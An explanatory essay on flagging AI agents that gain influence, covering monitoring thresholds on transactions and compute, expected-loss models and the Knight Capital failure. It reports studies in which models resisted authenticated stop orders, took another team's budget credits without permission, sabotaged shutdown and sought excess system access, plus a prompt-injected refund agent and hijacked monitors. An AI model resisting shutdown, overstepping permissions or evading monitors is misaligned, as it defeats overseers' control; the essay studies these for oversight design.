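# Flagging AI agents that gain significant influence: thresholds on transactions, compute, sub-agents and physical systems

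## The proposal to flag AI agents for influence

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little human supervision. A language model that only answers questions is not an agent, but it becomes one when someone connects it to a browser and a payment service and leaves it to work through a list of errands. Agents differ greatly in influence, which here means how much of their surroundings they can change, whether or not they do any harm. An agent that sorts one person's email has very little influence compared with one that pays a large company's suppliers, whose mistakes also cost more.

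Influence flagging is a way of deciding which agents to review. Someone picks an indicator, a countable quantity that stands in for influence, such as the dollars an agent moves in a day, and sets a threshold for it. An agent whose indicator rises above the threshold gets a flag, which sends it to review but is not a finding of wrongdoing. Unlike a cap of $10,000, which blocks any larger payment, a threshold of $10,000 sends the agent to a reviewer, who may well let the payment through.

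*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes the idea in roughly this form, in a single paragraph. Most of the paper is about who can observe agents and how. That comes first here too, because no one can apply a threshold to a quantity they cannot observe.

### Who sees what an agent does

The developer trains the underlying model or writes the software that turns it into an agent. The deployer runs the agent and serves it to users. These can be different firms, as when Microsoft deploys OpenAI's systems in its own products. The user instructs the agent and is normally also its principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Tool providers operate the outside services the agent uses, such as a flight-booking site or a bank's payment interface. Compute providers supply the hardware, often as a cloud service.

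Of these parties, the deployer can see the most of an agent's activity, because all the agent's instructions and outgoing requests pass through the deployer's systems. The deployer may choose not to store them, to protect users' privacy. A tool provider sees only the requests to its own service, and a bank sees that a payment was made but not what else the agent did. A compute provider can notice that a customer is using a lot of hardware, but Chan and colleagues leave open whether it can tell that the hardware is running agents.

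Some agents have no deployer. A user can download a model and run it on a rented or private machine, or build an agent from several firms' systems, none of which looks important enough to monitor. Even when agents have a deployer, visibility into them remains limited, partly because they act too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Visibility could be better, since software can record its own actions in more detail than human employees ever will, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out.

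### What the proposal contains

The paragraph sits in section 3.2 of the paper, on real-time monitoring: checks, probably automated, on an agent's activity as it happens. Such checks need not store anything, which matters to business customers who do not want a deployer keeping their data. Chan and colleagues suggest that a monitor could flag an agent that exerts significant influence in its environment, and they name four activities that might qualify:

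- economic transactions above a certain amount;
- use of substantial compute, meaning processing power;
- running a large number of sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts or directs;
- interfacing with a large number of physical systems at the same time.

The proposal's one-sentence justification is that acquiring influence may cause no harm in itself but magnifies the impact if the agent fails. This gives no reason to think that an influential agent is more likely to fail than a minor one. The proposal includes a possible response, which is to pause the flagged activity until the deployer can verify that the user has explicitly approved it.

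The proposal gives no numerical thresholds, only the terms "a certain amount", "substantial" and "large". It also gives no unit for compute and no period over which to count transactions, so a threshold of, say, a million dollars could apply to a single payment or to a year's total. Chan and colleagues set out to offer a range of options and call for more research before anyone implements them, so the absence of numbers is not an oversight. But a deployer who wants to adopt the proposal still has to decide nearly everything.

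The paper compares the pause to the way banks monitor transactions and suspend accounts when they suspect fraud. The comparison fits the pause better than the trigger, because a bank that suspects fraud has usually seen something odd, whereas an influence flag requires only size. The paper's later discussion of privacy includes a closer precedent. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets in the United States, collects identifying information on traders who transact above a specified threshold, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing, so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

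### Other reasons to flag an agent

Influence is only one possible ground for review, and it is easy to confuse with the others. Suppose a company has given the agent that pays its suppliers a list of approved firms.

Suppose an AI agent may pay only the firms on a list, and it pays $40 to a firm that is not listed. The payment breaks the rule regardless of the amount. Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring may be most suitable for violations like this, where software can instantly check a clear restriction.

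Suppose instead that the agent still pays only approved firms, but starts paying round sums at three in the morning after always paying exact amounts at noon. This anomaly might mean that someone has hijacked the agent, or that the finance department has changed its schedule.

Suppose that the agent pays approved firms on time and in the correct amounts, and that the total has reached $30 million a week because the company has grown. No rule forbids this. An anomaly monitor that compares each week with the last few may also miss the change, because growth of 2 per cent a week is small, though it compounds to 180 per cent over a year. A fixed threshold on dollars moved will flag the agent even though it has done nothing wrong. The flag is meant to identify influence in such cases, so the word "flag" misleads people who read it as an accusation.

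Capability evaluations test what a model can do, usually before release, and a developer may restrict a model that does alarmingly well on tasks such as hacking. But testing before release cannot account for users and deployers later fine-tuning the model or connecting it to new tools, and two instances of the same system can have quite different tools. A mediocre model that runs a payroll may score high on the four indicators, while a brilliant one with only a chat window can score zero on all of them.

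Finally, some overseers consider the domain in which an agent operates. Chan and colleagues suggest that financial trading, or platforms that handle pathogens, may justify closer monitoring regardless of the agent's scale. For example, an agent that helps one laboratory order pathogen samples moves hardly any money but operates in a high-risk domain.

### What "influence" could mean

The paragraph in section 3.2 does not define influence. Its only citation on the point is to MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark by Alexander Pan and colleagues that used text-based environments to measure trade-offs between earning rewards and behaving ethically. Those environments are very different from an agent controlling a real bank account.

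A later paper, *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), also draws on Pan and colleagues for its definition of power-seeking. Under this definition, an AI system seeks power when it tries to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its task requires. The researchers put seven language models in charge of a Linux machine, worked out the minimum access each task needed, and looked for any access beyond that. Across 2,800 tasks, and after correcting for the automated judges' errors, they estimated power-seeking rates of between 0 and about 5 per cent, depending on the model.

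A measure of excess is informative about a model's inclinations, at least in routine system administration, but it cannot be used to flag influence. The agent that pays suppliers needs authority over $30 million a week to do its job, so its excess is zero.

Two formal measures leave need out of the picture. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the older one, empowerment, in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain it by treating the agent's actions as a message that it sends into the world, and what its sensors later register as the message that comes back. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that this channel could carry:

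E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), with the maximum over all ways of choosing actions

Here s is the agent's present situation, A its action and S′ what follows. I is mutual information, which measures how much a person would learn about the outcome from knowing the action. If every action has one definite result, an agent that can bring about n distinguishable outcomes has log₂ n bits of empowerment, so eight outcomes give three bits. An agent whose actions change nothing it can perceive has zero. Klyubin's own illustrations included money in a bank account and the sugar concentration around a bacterium.

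The newer measure asks how well an agent could pursue many different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call it POWER. Draw a goal at random, in the form of a reward function R that gives every state of the world a score. Work out V*, the highest total score that the agent could collect from state s if it acted as well as possible, with a discount rate γ (between 0 and 1) that makes later rewards count for less. Subtract the score of the state that the agent is already in, since it has no choice about that. Rescale, so that the totals stay finite when γ approaches 1, and average over the goals:

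POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Suppose that each state's score is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states, and stay in whichever it prefers, has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

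The answer depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to reach the dead end, the dead end ranks as the most powerful position. Turner and colleagues accept this, but prove that in environments with certain symmetries the intuitive ranking holds for most distributions of goals.

Counts of dollars or processors are rough proxies for power in this sense, because the constraints on a resource matter about as much as its size. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives some support for such counts. It treats money, energy and compute as all-purpose resources, which add to an agent's power insofar as they make it more effective at any end it might have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that power as Turner and colleagues define it is not simply the number of resources or actions available, and that a resource may be irrelevant, expensive or subject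 to constraints. For example, a million-dollar account that needs two human signatures for every payment adds much less to an agent's power than the balance suggests.

### An idle agent with a large account

Empowerment and POWER describe what an agent could do, and Salge and colleagues say explicitly that a high value does not mean the agent is actually changing anything. The four indicators mostly record what an agent does (payments made, compute consumed) or what it holds at a given moment (sub-agents running, machines connected). Chan and colleagues shift between the two ideas within a couple of sentences. Their flag is for an agent that *exerts* influence, but their reason for it concerns the *acquisition* of influence. The difference matters for an idle agent but hardly matters for a busy one.

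A hypothetical company runs two AI agents. The ledger agent matches bank statements to invoices. It only needs to read the company's account, which holds $50 million, but whoever installed it gave it full banking credentials. It could leave the money alone or send the whole balance to any one of 1,023 payees, and so far it has sent nothing. The payments agent uses a separate account that staff top up to $300,000 each evening. Each day it can choose whether to pay each of three suppliers $100,000, and it always pays all three.

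| | Ledger agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Money moved in 22 working days | $0 | $6.6 million |
| Money within reach on any one day | $50 million | $300,000 |
| Possible outcomes on any one day | 1,024 | 8 |
| Empowerment over one day | 10 bits | 3 bits |
| POWER (random scores, lasting outcomes) | 0.999 | 0.889 |

A threshold of $1 million a month in transactions flags the payments agent but not the ledger agent, even though the ledger agent has a far larger exposure (the most a failure could cost before anyone stopped it). If an attacker took over both agents one morning and staff noticed that evening, the company could lose $50 million through the ledger agent and $300,000 through the payments agent.

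Setting thresholds in bits would be a mistake, even though both formal measures rank the two agents correctly. Empowerment counts outcomes regardless of how much is at stake, so the ledger agent would still have ten bits if its balance fell from $50 million to $50. POWER reduces a more than hundredfold difference in dollars to the difference between 0.889 and 0.999. It could reflect the stakes only if someone chose the goals to include them, in which case it would be simpler to use the dollar amounts directly.

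*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that the information flowing from an agent's actual actions to their results can never exceed its empowerment, because empowerment is a maximum over all ways of acting, including the agent's actual behaviour. A quiet record therefore gives a lower bound on the agent's potential influence but no upper bound. The information measure can also miss influence that an agent is exercising. The payments agent pays the same three suppliers every day without fail, so its actions are wholly predictable and carry zero bits, even though $6.6 million leaves the account. A dollar count is cruder but does register these payments.

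*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates something like empowerment for real agents from records of their behaviour, so it measures the influence they exercised. In one experiment, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shop's website before it could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.094 (true values cannot be negative, but the estimator is approximate). Song and colleagues conclude that such a score could help detect when an agent gains access to a restricted area, without anyone having to list such moments in advance.

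That would be valuable if it held up outside the laboratory, but there are reasons for caution. In a customer-service test, weak models scored high because they invented invalid tool calls and received a variety of error messages. In another test, one model's estimate rose because 40 per cent of its runs visited real websites outside the test environment. A flag would be useful to an overseer in the second case but not in the first. The score also misses influence through other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is a serious omission for an agent that directs sub-agents.

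*Active Inference* (2026) separates objective empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, from subjective empowerment, the control it believes it has. The ledger agent's instructions do not mention transfers, so it may have no representation of its ability to make them. This offers little protection, because the agent could learn of that ability from an attacker's message or a careless change to its instructions. A threshold should therefore be based on objective empowerment.

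A deployer has to look at the agent's permissions to find that figure, because a monitor that tracks only activity will show nothing until the first transfer. Outside their paragraph on influence, Chan and colleagues propose an agent identifier, a mark on an agent's requests that shows which agent is acting and for whom. The identifier could come with an "agent card", which could list the agent's permissions and the tools and services it can access. The ledger agent's card would show from the first day that it is permitted to make payments, but the deployer would still have to look up the balance.

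## Why the failure of an influential agent does more harm

Chan and colleagues justify influence flags by the damage that a failure would do, and a small model makes their reasoning explicit. An agent's expected loss over some period is the chance that it fails multiplied by its exposure. Exposure is roughly the rate at which the agent acts multiplied by the time until someone stops it:

expected loss = p × r × t

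Suppose an agent orders stock for a chain of shops. It can spend $2,000 a minute, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each day, and staff would need 30 minutes to stop it. If it wasted everything it spent in that time, a failure would cost $60,000, which makes the expected loss $60 a day. For an equally reliable agent that spends ten times as fast, a failure would cost $600,000 and the expected loss would be $600 a day. If the account held only $40,000, neither agent could lose more than that.

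The chance, the rate and the time are related, though the model treats them as unrelated. A deployer has good reason to test an agent more thoroughly before letting it pay a large company's suppliers. If testing cut the chance of failure to a tenth for every tenfold increase in exposure, the expected loss would stay the same. But attackers also have more reason to hijack an agent with a large account, so the chance of failure could rise or fall as exposure grows.

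Influence probably lengthens the time it takes to stop a failing agent, at least once people depend on it. Kaffes warns in the Columbia Engineering article *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may take hours or days to notice an agent's mistake. Chan and colleagues point out that even after people notice, stopping the agent may be difficult if that would set off further failures or put its user at a competitive disadvantage. Most people would immediately switch off an agent that sorts email, but they might hesitate for an hour before halting one that runs a payroll. If an agent handles twice as much money and people take twice as long to stop it, its exposure is four times as large.

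The agent may also disobey an order to stop. In their tests for power-seeking, Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert with an order to abandon the current task. The alert carried the correct code, but GPT-5.2 refused to comply in about 40 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the alerts. There was some reason for Claude to reject them, because they arrived as ordinary user messages, which an attacker could have sent. (The researchers could not send it a system message mid-conversation.) A deployer who wants to stop an agent quickly should therefore be able to revoke its credentials or shut down its servers, and not rely on telling it to stop.

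### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A fault in SMARS, an automated order router, cost the American brokerage Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. SMARS was conventional software, not an AI agent, but it traded with little supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back nine years. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

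SMARS took a customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the right number of shares. Its servers still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a count of completed trades to stop, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that kept this count and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight began installing new code that replaced Power Peg and reused its on-switch, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When customers' orders reached that server on 1 August, they activated Power Peg, which kept trading after the orders were filled because it no longer had the count. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

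The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, a figure nobody could have guessed from the 212 small retail orders. The model therefore has to use the rate an agent could reach when it fails, not its normal rate.

Knight took 45 minutes to stop the fault, even though senior staff saw large positions building up in one account when the market opened. Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Once trading began, technicians tried to find the cause while the router was still connected to the market, and they had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. One attempted repair removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made them run Power Peg as well.

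Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, counting both the shares Knight had bought and those it had sold without owning them. At the average rate they grew, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic cap could have worked at that speed, but a human reviewer could not have responded to a flag in time.

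An agent this fast has to be flagged before it fails, based on what it can do. SMARS would have been an obvious candidate, since it handled 1 per cent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. A reviewer who receives an influence flag should ask what would happen if the agent malfunctioned. The SEC found that Knight's compliance reviews had listed the firm's existing controls without considering this question for SMARS.

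Knight's failure also gave some other investors worse prices (and others better ones). In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades by volume while the price moved by more than 10 per cent. A deployer that estimates expected loss from its own accounts will leave out these costs to others. Regulation may not correct for this. The SEC (2013) settled the Knight case for $12 million, in its first enforcement action under the rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

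### When many agents fail together

Knight's failure could spread from one server to the other seven because they all still held the same old code. This is a common failure, in which one fault makes many agents or machines fail together. Such failures can make many minor agents as dangerous as one major agent.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents. Each handles $10,000 and has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing all of it on any given day. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.001 × $10,000, or $10,000 a day, whether the agents fail independently or all at once, but the size and frequency of the losses differ between the two cases.

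| | Independent failures | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per day | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Chance of a day without losses | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a year without losses | practically zero | 69% |
| Chance of losing more than $100,000 in a day | about 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss if that happens | usually $110,000 | $10 million |

If the failures are independent, about one agent fails each day, and a loss above $100,000 requires at least 11 failures on the same day. A company with $2 million in reserves could absorb these losses indefinitely if its income covered the average loss of $10,000 a day. If the agents share a fault, the same company will most likely have a first year without failures and then go bankrupt in a single day. Its clean record would be at most very weak evidence of safety.

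The figures in the common-failure column also apply to a single agent that handles $10 million and has the same 0.1 per cent chance of failing. This gives a reason to care about size even if expected loss stays the same, because a company can plan for many small losses but may not survive one large one. A threshold of $1 million per agent would flag the single agent but none of the thousand smaller ones, although the risk is the same in both cases.

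Real agents will fall somewhere between the two columns, but even a small risk of common failure makes a very large loss much more likely. If only 1 per cent of each agent's risk came from a shared fault, the company would have a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of losing the whole $10 million. That is about a thousand times the chance of losing even $100,000 through independent failures.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), gives reasons to expect agents to share faults. Developers train different models on similar data with similar methods, and a malicious prompt that corrupts one model often works on others. Agents also rely on the same power supplies and internet connections. Chan and colleagues add that agents built on the same foundation model may share its vulnerabilities, and that every sub-agent is another point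 of failure.

When many agents fail at once, the damage can also take longer to stop. Shavit and colleagues imagine a company whose loan-approval chatbot fails 1 per cent of the time and which employs a few people to handle those cases. If all the chatbots fail at once, the staff face a hundred times their usual work and loan approval halts. Concerned employees would struggle to justify keeping more people on hand, because routine operation gives no sign of the danger. Automated monitoring can fail along with the agents too. If the monitor is itself a language model, the malicious prompt that hijacks an agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it, and then nobody hears about the incident.

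In its chapter on benefits, the same white paper calls agenticness, a system's ability to pursue complex goals with little supervision, an "impact multiplier". Shavit and colleagues mean that the effects of AI as a whole, good and bad, will come sooner and be larger as systems become more agentic. Chan and colleagues' claim is about influence, which an agent can have without much agenticness, as SMARS did. Still, influence multiplies benefits too. For example, pausing an agent that orders stock for shops leaves some shelves empty, even if the deployer then finds nothing wrong with the agent.

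### Reversibility and stakes

In the model so far, whatever a failing agent spends is permanently lost. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, instead treats reversibility as one of three factors that determine the need for monitoring. The other two are the stakes of the agent's actions and its affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. The report's examples of irreversible actions include financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages, while work in a test environment counts as reversible.

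The fourth factor in the model is reversibility, measured as the share of the exposure that nobody can recover. Knight built up positions of $6.65 billion and lost $460 million on them, so its share was about 7 per cent. If SMARS had wired $6.65 billion to strangers, Knight might have recovered very little. Using the same dollar threshold for share purchases and outgoing transfers would therefore be too strict for the purchases or too lax for the transfers.

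Many actions can be undone only for a while. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is supposed to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake but instead buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which its user notices only after the refund period has ended. If the airline gives full refunds for 24 hours, a user who checks every evening can get the whole fare back, while one who checks only on Sundays may lose it. A delay in noticing can give the agent time to make more mistakes and can also make the earlier ones permanent.

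Stakes are harder to put into the model because they are not always financial. In Partnership on AI's scheme, scheduling meetings and summarising text are low-stakes tasks, while high-stakes tasks include those that affect someone's health or could alter critical code. An agent that adjusts the medication of ten patients a day acts far less often than one that sends 10,000 calendar invitations, but its failure could kill someone. None of the four indicators measures this difference, so a deployer needs lower thresholds where a single action can do serious harm.

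Partnership on AI gives categories but no numbers, and the categories can conflict. For example, the calendar agent's task is low-stakes, but its messages are irreversible. The affordances on the list, such as memory that persists between sessions and the freedom to choose tools, mainly affect the other parts of the model. They make failures harder to catch in time because the failures are subtler or more likely to cascade.

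### Unneeded influence as evidence of failure

The arguments above concern an agent that works properly until something goes wrong. A separate reason to watch influence is that an agent that acquires more than it needs may already have gone wrong. This argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as money or staying switched on, help with almost any goal, so capable agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) cites Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom for this idea, and work by Turner and colleagues as part of its formal basis.

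A simple example based on the work of Turner and colleagues shows how the formal argument works. An agent stands at a junction where one path leads to a single lasting outcome and the other leads to a choice of nine. Its goal gives each of the ten outcomes a random score, with each equally likely to score highest. For 90 per cent of goals, the best policy is therefore to take the path with nine outcomes, even if the agent doesn't value having options for their own sake.

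The 90 per cent figure assumes random goals and perfect planning, and an agent that a company has trained to pay invoices has neither. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but says the claim may not predict much, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The paper says the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which an invoice-paying agent does not have.

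Other critics argue that instrumental divergence is also natural, because agents with different goals may need different means. For example, a payroll agent benefits from access to a second bank account but not from a fleet of delivery robots. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) treats such criticism as a reason to demand better evidence, not to dismiss the concern. It also warns that a model can produce power-seeking text without having a corresponding goal.

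In 2025, researchers reported that language models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple maths tasks, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues recount that follow-up analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. In their own experiment, designed to avoid this problem, they gave ten models seven office-like tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut, and varied the conditions. In one task, a team's cloud budget was about to run out. The agent could scale down services and request more money, or it could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

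The models took shortcuts of this kind in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. When the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. This rose to 37 of 210 when the researchers blocked the official route. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the rate fell from about 8 per cent to about 0.5 per cent if the researchers made the shortcut useless for the task, which suggests that its usefulness was part of the cause.

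This supports a modest version of instrumental convergence, in which some agents take resources without permission when they need them to finish a job, but not the idea that agents accumulate power for later use. In most cases the model tried the official route first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users. However, the tasks were short and each involved a single agent, so we can infer little from them about cases like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

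Acquiring influence that a task does not require is different from acquiring it without permission. Azarm and colleagues looked for the first, and their results show that a monitor can easily mistake an error for a strategy. Their automated judge reported power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks, but human reviewers rejected 11 of these. Some of the remaining cases also looked more like confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, could see the names of upcoming tasks and started on them without instructions, guessing what they required. In the blocked-budget task, the agent needed the other team's credits to succeed, so a monitor would have caught the transfer by checking permissions but not by comparing the agent's resources with its needs.

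### Agents that are large because someone wanted them to be

One objection to both arguments is that most influential agents are just large, authorised deployments. A bank's payment agent, for example, moves a lot of money because the bank has many customers.

The objection seriously weakens the second argument, at least as a basis for thresholds on size. Suppose one agent in 1,000 has acquired influence improperly, half of such agents exceed the threshold, and 5 per cent of ordinary agents exceed it too. (These figures are invented, and they favour the threshold.) Then only about 1 per cent of the flagged agents have done anything improper. The threshold would also miss many important cases. In one run of the budget task, the model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, far too little to exceed a threshold designed for large deployments. The second argument instead supports checking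 permissions and detecting when an agent gains access that nobody gave it.

The first argument still holds, because it doesn't depend on the flagged agents misbehaving. SMARS, for example, was fully authorised. The objection does show that a reviewer wastes time by asking only whether a large agent is legitimate, since the answer will nearly always be yes. It is more useful to ask how fast the agent could act if it failed, who would notice, and how quickly that person could stop it. If the deployer has good answers, there is little point in asking again until the agent's exposure grows.

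This is a problem for the pause that Chan and colleagues suggest, which ends once the deployer has verified the user's approval. Verifying approval would help against an agent that had acquired money or computing power without permission, but it would not reduce the impact of a failure. Knight wanted SMARS to trade and would have confirmed this if asked. To reduce Knight's exposure, a reviewer would have had to require an automatic limit on the router's positions or a procedure for disconnecting it within seconds.

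## Counting transactions

Money is the easiest of the four indicators to measure, because every payment has an amount, a time and a recipient. Chan and colleagues propose to flag "economic transactions above a certain amount", but an overseer could measure these by the value of each payment, the total over some period, the number of payments, the number of counterparties (the people or firms on the other side), the money lost, or the money an agent holds and owes.

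The choice of what to count decides which agents get flagged. Three invented agents each move $80,000 in a day, and each has gone wrong. The data buyer is stuck in a loop and has bought the same $4 record from one seller 20,000 times. The refund agent works in customer service, where a fraudster has found wording that makes it pay anyone who uses it, and 1,000 people have collected $80 each. The trading agent started with $20,000, borrowed $60,000 and put all of it into a cryptocurrency, whose price then fell by 10 per cent.

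| | Data buyer | Refund agent | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest payment | $4 | $80 | $4,000 |
| Total in 24 hours | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Number of payments | 20,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Counterparties | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Trading loss | none | none | $8,000 |
| Debt at the end of the day | none | none | $60,000 |

### Value per payment

A threshold on the value of each payment guards against a single large mistake or theft. The software needs no record of earlier payments, and it can hold a payment until a reviewer has checked it. If an attacker told the ledger agent described earlier to send its $50 million elsewhere in one payment, a threshold of either $100 or $1 million would flag it.

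Neither would catch the data buyer. It pays $4 every 4.3 seconds, so by the end of the day it has spent $80,000 without making a payment anywhere near $100. Lowering the threshold to $3 would produce 20,000 flags, one for each payment, and would still miss an agent that paid $2.99 at a time.

Real agents make payments this small, and much smaller. In May 2026 Circle, the company behind the digital dollar USDC, launched wallets for AI agents and a way to send as little as $0.000001, so a million payments can add up to one dollar. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes such payments, which one piece of software makes to another for data or computing power, from purchases an agent makes for a person, such as a flight. These purchases are about as large as any shopper's, so a threshold per payment suits them reasonably well.

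The best evidence on the small payments concerns x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource when it requests it. Visa counted 109.6 million x402 payments between May 2025 and April 2026, worth about $15.0 million, or about 14 cents each on average. (Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent, which doesn't fit these totals.) Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?* reports 176 million payments by agents, worth $73 million, or about 41 cents each. On Visa's figures, at most one payment in 730 could have exceeded $100, even if all the others were worth nothing.

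### Total in a rolling window

The obvious remedy is to add the payments up. At any moment t, the total over a window of length T is

total(t) = sum of all payments made between t − T and t

The window rolls forward with the clock because a count that restarts at midnight is easy to evade. An agent that spends $9,000 just before midnight and $9,000 just after stays below $10,000 on both calendar days, but its rolling 24-hour total reaches $18,000.

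A rolling threshold of $10,000 a day would flag the data buyer after three hours. If a reviewer took another hour to stop it, the company would lose about $13,300 instead of $80,000. But a faulty agent might not spread its payments over the day. At 100 payments a second, the data buyer would pass $10,000 in 25 seconds and reach $80,000 in under three and a half minutes, before a reviewer could prevent the loss, as at Knight Capital.

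The length of the window also matters. An agent that moves $9,000 every day never crosses a daily threshold of $10,000, though it moves $270,000 in 30 days. A monthly threshold of $100,000 alone would not flag the data buyer until its second day. A deployer therefore needs at least two windows, a short one for bursts and a long one for steady accumulation.

The total also depends on which transfers are counted. Visa left out tests and trades that people make with themselves to inflate activity, and notes that the raw totals are higher. A deployer must similarly decide whether to count transfers between two accounts of the same principal. These transfers change nothing for anyone else, so including them exaggerates the agent's influence. But excluding them can hide a gain in influence, because a transfer may move money from an account the agent can only read into one it can spend from.

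The rolling total is probably the best single measure of what an agent does with money, but it is crude. All three agents in the table have the same total, so a reviewer who knew only that figure could not tell a loop from a fraud or a bad investment.

### Number of payments and counterparties

A count of payments would pick out the data buyer at once, since few legitimate jobs require 20,000 purchases from one seller. Limits on frequency also slow a failure down. The *Policy cookbook* in the documentation for Kova Wallet, a small open-source project, gives the example of an agent that may spend up to 0.1 SOL (the Solana network's currency) per payment and 0.5 SOL per day, and may make at most two payments per minute. A faulty agent would need at least two minutes to spend its daily allowance, instead of about a second without the frequency limit.

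The number of transactions is a poor measure of influence, especially when payments are very small. An agent that made 10,000 payments at Circle's minimum would spend one cent in total. The count also depends on whether an observer counts payments or settlements. Circle's *Custom policies* and its related guidance describe settling these payments in batches, so counting settlements gives a lower number.

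A network can carry most of the payments but little of the money. Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data, recorded 18.3 million x402 payments worth $2.59 billion in August 2026. The Base network carried 53.1 per cent of the payments but only 1.4 per cent of their value, while Arbitrum carried 1.9 per cent of the payments and 90.0 per cent of the value. That works out to an average payment of under $4 on Base and about $6,700 on Arbitrum. An overseer would have sent reviewers to Base if it ranked networks by number of payments, but to Arbitrum if it ranked them by value.

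Much of the Arbitrum money may not be agents' purchases. Bitquery points out that a deposit at a trading venue, or a transfer between blockchains, looks the same in the data as a purchase by an agent. It suggests telling them apart by size and by where the money goes, because an exchange collects deposits at one address while a market has many sellers. But an overseer who assumes that agents pay fractions of a cent will overlook the agent that pays a company's suppliers, which is the one most worth reviewing.

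Counting counterparties would flag the refund agent, whose 1,000 small payments to 1,000 people look harmless by amount, but it would also flag every payroll agent in a large firm. Counting *new* counterparties works better, since a payroll agent pays mostly the same people each month. This count would still miss a theft that sends everything to one address. On a blockchain, one person can also own a thousand addresses. Circle's wallets allow a stricter rule that limits the agent to paying addresses on a list.

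### Losses, holdings and debts

A threshold on losses is usually a percentage of the starting value:

loss = (starting value − present value) / starting value

The trading agent has lost $8,000 of its original $20,000, or 40 per cent. None of its 20 orders was unusually large for a trader, so only its losses and debts show that anything is wrong. But a threshold on losses is crossed only after some of the harm has happened, and stopping the agent does not undo its earlier trades. If the agent had finished buying before the price fell, a 5 per cent threshold would have stopped it once the price had dropped by 1.25 per cent. The account would have kept losing money as the price fell further, because it still held the coins.

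Losses are also hard to define outside trading. When the data buyer pays $4 for a record, nobody can call the payment a loss without knowing that the record is worthless. A percentage also doesn't show how much money is at stake, since 5 per cent of $1,000 is $50 and 5 per cent of $50 million is $2.5 million.

More fundamentally, losses are evidence that an agent has failed and a poor measure of its influence. An agent that turned $20,000 into $2 million would have a hundred times as much money to lose, but it would never cross a threshold on losses. It would cross one on holdings, which are the closest measure of exposure. A threshold on holdings would also flag the idle ledger agent, which holds $50 million and makes no payments. Holdings would understate the influence of the agent that pays suppliers $300,000 each day if the overseer checked its account in the evening, after the money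 had gone out. The overseer should therefore record the highest balance of the day.

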